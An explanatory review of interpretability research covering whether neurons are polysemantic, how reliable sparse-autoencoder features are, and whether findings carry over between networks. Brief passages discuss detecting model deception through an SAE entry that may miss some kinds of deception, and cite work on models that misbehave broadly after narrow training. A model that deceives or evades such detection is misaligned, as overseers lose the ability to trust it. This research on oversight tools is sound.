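### A co-author's retraction

Cammarata now rejects that step in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

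Cammarata's strongest point concerns the car circuit. If the dog neurons store "car" for later use, a later part of the network should use that combination, but he says none does. He now regards the circuit as ordinary generalization. It was the only example *Zoom In* gave, and as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, he also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of a V shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, the neuron should respond to a plain V, and respond much less to cats and cars once the V is removed. Without such a test, his explanation is only plausible, because people can find something in common between almost any two objects after the fact.

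Cammarata has better evidence for how neurons in language models come to look mixed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its development during training shows how each of these led to the next, though they might look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. He calls this recursive generalization and believes it accounts for most of the remaining cases.

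He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but made the kind of architectural changes that help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things. He reports that they instead covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

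That is the most direct test in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. But it covers only one family of image models and depends on judgements about what is interpretable.

### The 90% figure

Cammarata's essay includes a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have large negative or large positive activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

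These figures measure different things because the studies used different models, tools, standards for counting a neuron as understood, and units of analysis. For example, a neuron that responds to cats when its activation is positive and to tax law when it is negative counts as mixed as a whole, but each of its two poles counts as clean when scored separately.

Cammarata warns against relying on his exact percentage. It depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. An automated tool reported that this neuron also responded to unrelated things, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.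 Cammarata says he gave an overall figure because early reviewers felt lost without one.

### The critics

Three of the researchers quoted in *Media Monitor* were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, however, he defends the field, pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

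Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing each neuron's main function doesn't explain how many neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

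Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Cammarata also said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that the work was not a full solution.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes outside replication more valuable, though it doesn't count against the findings.

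### The companion paper and an outside check

In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feedforward block in such a model consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations for each token to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly justifies looking at strong activations, but not looking at only a few dozen of them. For a neuron that processes every token in a 10-billion-token corpus, the top 3% is 300 million positions.

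Sparse activity doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning, since a neuron that responded only to cats and cars would also be inactive most of the time. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped the results into "modes" and found that most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

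They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would also do well, because random text seldom mentions any state. A harder test would include passages about other states, such as Utah.

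Their simulation test is more demanding. They ablated a neuron, then put back activations predicted from its description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, so the descriptions capture much of what matters for the output, at least for strong activations.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked the sparsity result on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each model had to keep for each token. In every family of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

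| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap comes from how they counted, because they left intact a shared expert that processes every token in their model. Once inneratom-ai included this expert, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons.

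In two other mixture-of-experts models, they found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, that expert's neurons will respond only to those kinds. They had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

These results limit how useful clean neurons would be in practice. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had one clear function, a full account of a single token would involve about 286,000 neurons.

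### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, judged neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and one about who wrote a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but their answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron contributes "John" to the output in both cases. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention the name.

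A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron that mixed "cat" and "car" in its output would therefore add both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts in a neuron's contribution in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They interpreted the contributions with a tool called the J-lens, so the figure depends on that tool's accuracy. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

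### Superposition in the residual stream

Superposition may exist in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the feedforward (MLP) neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

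One of Linsefors's reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the 12 feedforward layers have 36,864 neurons, which all write to the same 768 numbers, so their contributions cannot all be at right angles. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Her remaining evidence is that a Goodfire method, which splits a network's weights into components, found fewer active components in the feedforward layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

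Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson still treat neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), as many in the field do. But the problem they study would remain even if each neuron represented a single feature. When many components communicate through a narrow residual stream, two unrelated components can be strongly connected in the weights. In the triangle above, storing A changes the reading for B by −0.5 before negative values are set to zero, although the features are unrelated. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens. A researcher who read a circuit directly from such connections would include links that don't affect the model's behaviour.

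### What would settle the question

We still don't know why neurons look mixed. The toy networks prove that superposition is possible, but not that it explains any particular neuron in a real model. Cammarata has weakened the original evidence, but his alternative explanation depends heavily on judgements about which concepts are related.

Blind labelling would test those judgements. Researchers would draw neurons at random and collect examples that activate them weakly as well as strongly, from several datasets. They would mix in examples from random directions and from artificial "neurons", each made by combining the examples of two unrelated neurons. Raters who did not know the source of each set would decide whether its examples reflected one main function. If the artificial sets passed nearly as often as the real ones, the 90% figure would mean little. Tigges and colleagues' paper includes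 random-direction baselines, and inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of the 90% claim.

Even a clear result would not show why concepts share a neuron. Superposition requires that later parts of the network recover a feature from a combination of neurons, as *Zoom In* supposed for cars. Researchers could look for such a combination in a language model, patch it in, and check whether later neurons respond as if the feature were present. They would also need to confirm that the combination occurs on ordinary inputs, since Makelov and colleagues showed that the patch itself can create the effect.

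Cammarata's experiment with network size offers the clearest comparison, and researchers could repeat it with language models by training models of different sizes on the same text and having blind raters judge their neurons. The results would favour superposition if more neurons in the smaller models responded to mixtures of unrelated concepts, and Cammarata's account if those neurons responded to broader but coherent concepts.

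## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders real?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces a network's neurons with a larger set of directions learned from its activations. Many researchers hoped these would be the features the network really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that a developer with a complete list of a model's features might be able to check that the model will never lie.

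### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by z. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

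‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which favours rebuilding x from only a few active entries of z. SAEs usually keep every direction at length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries of z.

Newer designs control the number of active entries in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest entries in z, BatchTopK applies that limit on average across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. In one experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), an SAE described 2,304 activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B using 73,728 entries, with about 160 active at a time.

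A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a language model's activations accurately from a few features at a time. Its loss doesn't measure how the model uses those activations, so the features it learns may not be the ones the model uses.

### How researchers label and score the entries

A dictionary of this size is too large to label by hand, so researchers label it with another language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 samples of text that activated an entry and asked it to describe the entry. A model then used the description to predict the entry's activation on other text. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five entries of one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The two highest scores went to entries for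 the number 5 and the letter W.

Another method, which needs less computation, has a model use the label to predict which passages activate the entry. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that did and 50 random ones that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable. A high score shows that the label predicts when the entry is active, but like a probe's accuracy, it doesn't show that the network uses the entry.

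Suppose a developer finds an entry labelled "deceptive replies" and concludes from its inactivity that a model was honest. That conclusion relies on four assumptions:

- The network represents deception along a single direction.
- The SAE has recovered that direction.
- Another SAE would have found the same feature, with the same boundaries.
- An entry with a convincing label is also good at detecting or controlling what the label describes.

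### Features that need more than one direction

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature lies along one direction, and an activation is the sum of a few features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) questions whether every feature lies along a single direction. The researchers grouped SAE entries with similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found that the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century were each arranged in order around a circle.

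A circle needs two numbers. If Monday is day 0, day k lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The first number is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't tell them apart without the second.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They then edited the model's activation at the day or month, moving it to another point on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that position. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 day questions, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

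The assumption that every feature is a single direction was false in the cases tested, where some features formed circles. A weaker version of the assumption still holds, because each circle lies in a plane within the space of activations. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. If the days of the week form a circle, an autoencoder's entry for "Monday" captures only part of it, and a researcher who studied that entry alone would miss the structure that the model uses for arithmetic.

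### Readable features in random networks

The random baseline tests the second assumption. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored the labels of 100 entries from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word.

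Training the networks changed which entries the SAEs found, although the average score did not reflect this. In random networks, entries at every depth typically responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, and some of them still had accurate labels.

Heap and colleagues offer a partial defence of SAEs. Text has a sparse structure of its own, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. Let s be the list of properties present in a text, and let D hold a direction for each, so that the input to a layer is Ds. If the layer multiplies this by random weights W, the result is

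W(Ds) = (WD)s

The same few properties are still present in a random network, but along new directions. An SAE that recovers them has found real information about the text, but this is not evidence that the network learned anything. The same is true of the probes that detect sentiment in a random BERT.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used several controls, comparing SAE entries with single neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. SAE entries were far more interpretable in early layers, but by layer 4 they were about as interpretable as the output of independent component analysis, and in the final layer their advantage was minimal. They did not test a random network.

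In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared trained and random networks using one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues report that the scores separated the two well. They also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones when the models were small, but that the gap narrowed in larger models, so the 2023 result did not carry over to them.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

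Nobody has a list of a real network's features, so Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each with a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The researchers gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, which are also unknown for a real network.

They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. They measured recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

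When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

Even when every feature was equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, so rarity was not the only cause of failure. TopK recovered 99.9% of them under the same condition. BatchTopK's explained variance was still about 0.67, which shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct well while finding almost none of the right features.

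The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. But on real activations, TopK had no clear advantage over partly random versions of itself, so its success on artificial data is weak evidence that it finds a real network's features.

### Partly random dictionaries

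On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training they restricted. The first froze the decoder's directions at random values, and the second froze the encoder's weights at random values. The third trained the decoder's directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

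| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single entry at recognizing a concept | Score for editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in the second column. The last column gives scores for edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. In the paper's headline comparison, the restricted SAEs score 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained SAEs score 0.90.

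The paper's summary that the baselines "match" full training is too strong. Across two models and three layers, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better concept recognition in 21 and better editing in 20. The restricted versions are also less random than they may seem. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to the starting direction. In the version that kept directions this close to where they started, the encoder could also learn freely when to activate each entry.

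Still, if these scores measured whether an SAE had found the network's features, a dictionary with random directions should score much worse than a trained one. A random dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will have some that match any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

The assumption that a dictionary recovers the network's features was false in the artificial cases tested. Researchers have never shown that it holds for real language models, because the scores they relied on can be high even when the assumption is false.

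### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize the overall similarity between partners, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

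The two SAEs for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their 32,768 entries, and the two for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched entries still had good labels. For example, one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, but the closest entry in the other SAE was unrelated.

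SAEs with the original sparsity penalty shared more entries than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small SAEs with that penalty had found more than 90% of entries shared. Longer training increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, although one would expect them to increase it if larger SAEs were converging on a true list of features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which entries reappear across runs. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

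Switching off stable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than switching off unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable entries for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable entries are active less often. The unstable entries mostly responded to surface details, and 38.9% of their descriptions mentioned a substring (part of a word), compared with 11.3% for stable entries.

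Together, though, the unstable entries covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so they were not just noise. Just as many different pairs of directions can describe the same plane, each SAE seems to have learned a different set of directions for the same region. We would also expect this instability for a feature like the weekday circle, which an SAE has to approximate with several entries.

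Paulo and Belrose found that the learned dictionary depends on the random seed in three language models and several SAE designs, so the assumption that training yields one unique dictionary is false in general. A large stable core can remain across seeds, but the 75% figure comes from a small model and a modest dictionary, and their results suggest that the core shrinks as dictionaries grow.

### Larger dictionaries

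Dictionary size also affects what an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives a unique, complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. The reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 entries to 1.14 with 98,304.

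Other entries in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several from the smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs only its "blue square" entry. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, although the network has only six features.

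Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152-entry dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore meaningful, but they may not be the network's basic units either, because the second SAE has the same sparsity incentive as the first and explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

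### Entries with hidden exceptions

An entry with a clear label can also fail to activate in some cases the label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an entry in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that activated on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate entry specific to that word carried the information about its first letter instead. They call this feature absorption.

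The sparsity penalty explains why it happens. Let the first of two activations stand for "starts with S" and the second for the word "short". Most words that begin with S give (1, 0), while "short" gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries rebuild both exactly:

| Dictionary | Directions of its two entries | Entries active for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Both, at 1 each | 2λ |
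| Absorption | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | Only the second, at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The penalty for the other S-words is λ in both cases, so the second dictionary has the lower loss. Training therefore favours an "S" entry that does not activate on "short".

In the real SAE, the "short" entry pointed only slightly in the direction a linear probe had learned for "starts with S" (cosine similarity 0.12). But it activated about five times as strongly as the main "S" entry, which made up for the weak alignment. Ablating the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the entry, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

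They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those where the main entry is completely inactive and one other entry dominates.

Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds may not expose this problem, because every run minimizes the same kind of loss and several SAEs could learn an "S" entry with the same exception. An entry for deception could likewise fail to activate on a particular kind of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal this.

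### From a readable label to a useful feature

In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no SAE entry recognized first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe did. The probe has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples, but a developer who already knows what to look for can usually make them.

Other work from 2025 also found SAEs disappointing on practical tasks. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* and gave SAE research lower priority. Wu and colleagues reported that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" at steering language models. Korznikov and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that other methods often do better. They also cite *Are sparse autoencoders useful?*, a case study of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, as part of the evidence that SAEs generalize poorly across tasks and settings.

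Steering means adding an entry's direction to the activations while the model generates text, for example to make it write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and had another model judge whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

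The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30 (Kendall's τ). If you pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one will steer better only about 65% of the time. The correlation also varied with the SAE's design. It was 0.42 for JumpReLU and −0.20 for Gated, though the Gated estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Wang and colleagues then chose entries by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over an earlier selection method. Among the entries chosen this way, the correlation between steering score and interpretability was close to zero.

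The assumption that a feature with a readable label is useful was therefore false in the cases tested. Some features steer the model well, but researchers have to find them by measuring their effects.

### What the 2026 work leaves standing

SAE researchers have tried to fix several of these problems. To make dictionaries more consistent, they have tied entries to examples in the data, trained on text written by the model itself, and ordered entries so that the first few give a rough reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues combined entries from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and was much more stable.

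Greater stability makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the network uses the dictionary entries. Further training made some stable entries less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. A dictionary chosen only for stability may leave out real information.

The case for SAEs is stronger when they are used to find things that nobody thought to look for. Unlike an ordinary probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with an SAE, then used interventions to show that language models rely on such circles for arithmetic. Korznikov and colleagues cite an example from safety research, *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), which is about models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow task.

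The results above don't rule out using SAEs to suggest features, because researchers can test a suggested feature before relying on it, and a false lead wastes only time. Using an SAE to show that a model lacks a feature is much riskier, because the feature may be too rare for the SAE's dictionary to include, or a more specific entry may activate instead of it in the case that matters.

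## Do findings carry over from one network to another?

A feature that passes such tests has still been shown in only one network. Much of the most detailed interpretability work uses small or old models such as GPT-2, which need little compute and are easy to analyze. Anyone who applies its results to a current model, or last year's results to this year's model, has to assume that the two networks work alike inside.

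Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, stated this assumption: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had seen two kinds of simple detector, one for curves and one for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in several image models with different designs and training data, but did not know whether these were typical. They also warned that correlated neurons in two networks may detect different things. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated.

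If the claim held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and use it to interpret each new model. If the claim were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models individually "and hope they stop changing every year".

### Three versions of the claim

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality from weak universality. A third claim, about whole representations, concerns only how networks arrange their inputs, such as whether they give similar activations to two pictures of cars.

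| Version | What the networks share | What a result on one suggests about another |
|---|---|---|
| Strong universality | The same features and circuits | The same circuit is there |
| Weak universality | A family of solutions | Some member of the family is there |
| Similar representations | The arrangement of inputs | It treats the same inputs as alike |

Papers use "strong universality" in different ways. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it to mean that the representations themselves converge, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

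### Matching units in image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained the same image classifier four times, starting from different random weights each time. The four networks were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). They then matched each unit in one network to the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

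In the convolutional layers, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some units had an almost perfect counterpart while others had no close counterpart. The average match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

Some units matched much less well when each unit needed a different partner. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may devote different numbers of units to the same subject. If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, one of the six has no partner. They concluded that the networks shared regions of activation space but divided them into different directions. SAEs trained on the same network differ in much the same way.

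### Group operations

Researchers can compare networks more closely on small arithmetic tasks, where they can try to work out the whole algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues used groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, the network has to output the single reordering with the same effect as doing one after the other.

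Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks turn each of the two reorderings into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiply the matrices, and score every possible answer against the product. Each group of reorderings has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any mixture of them. The researchers trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and trained networks from another 50 seeds on the reorderings of five objects.

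All the networks seemed to use this algorithm, but the mix of matrix sets varied with the seed. Networks most often used two sets, though some used more, and the order in which they learned the sets also varied. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Judging whether a finding carries over requires interpreting each network correctly. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for five and six objects and found a different algorithm from the one the original team had described. In their account, the network sorts reorderings into sets, such as all those that put object 5 in first place, and identifies the answer by the sets it belongs to. Both teams had supported their explanations with interventions.

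In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. They also applied a stricter test from Gross and colleagues, in which a program uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Using their own explanation, the program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects, and it ran three times faster than trying every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The other 55% of these networks may work in ways that the new explanation doesn't fully capture either.

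### Two ways to add on a clock face

Even weak universality came into question when Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to a network's design led it to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. In modular addition, sums wrap around at a limit, which was 59 in their experiments, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12.

Both algorithms place each number t on a circle at an angle of 30° × t. To add 3 and 10, which should give 1, the network starts with two points:

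3 → (0, 1) and 10 → (0.5, −0.866)

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

x = 0 × 0.5 − 1 × (−0.866) = 0.866

y = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.866) = 0.5

The new point lies at 30°, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives (0.25, 0.067). This lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The averages of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this by approximately doubling the angle, using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units:

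x = |0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183

y = (|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|) / √2 = 0.095

This point lies at about 27°, which is closer to 1 than to any other number.

The two algorithms give the same answer here, but the Pizza's signal for the right answer gets weaker as the inputs a and b get further apart on the circle. The signal's strength is about |cos(15° × (a − b))| for the Pizza and 1 for the Clock.

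| Sum | Right answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 + 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 + 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Opposite numbers average to the centre of the circle, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 with a single circle. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

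Zhong and colleagues identified the algorithms partly from the networks' outputs. In a transformer whose attention weights were all equal, the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A transformer with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock. As they gradually changed one design into the other, the networks switched sharply between algorithms. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles, and the researchers left the others for later study.

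Both networks solved the task perfectly, so researchers could not tell from accuracy which algorithm each one used. Knowing the algorithm still helps predict how damage will affect a network. A researcher who had studied only the Clock would not expect a damaged network to fail mainly on numbers that are far apart.

### Are they really different algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that these networks hardly differ. They examined groups of neurons, instead of single ones, in the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both models, the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza predicts, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation.

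They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On their measure of difference, the designs with equal and ordinary attention were 0.02 apart, while a simpler network that adds its inputs directly was about 0.1 from each. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A fourth design, which keeps the two inputs separate, learned a doughnut shape instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened doughnut, so they place both shapes in the same family.

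*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes all known solutions to modular addition as versions of one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network combines the sets. The paper compares this algorithm to a standard search procedure that two programmers might code differently.

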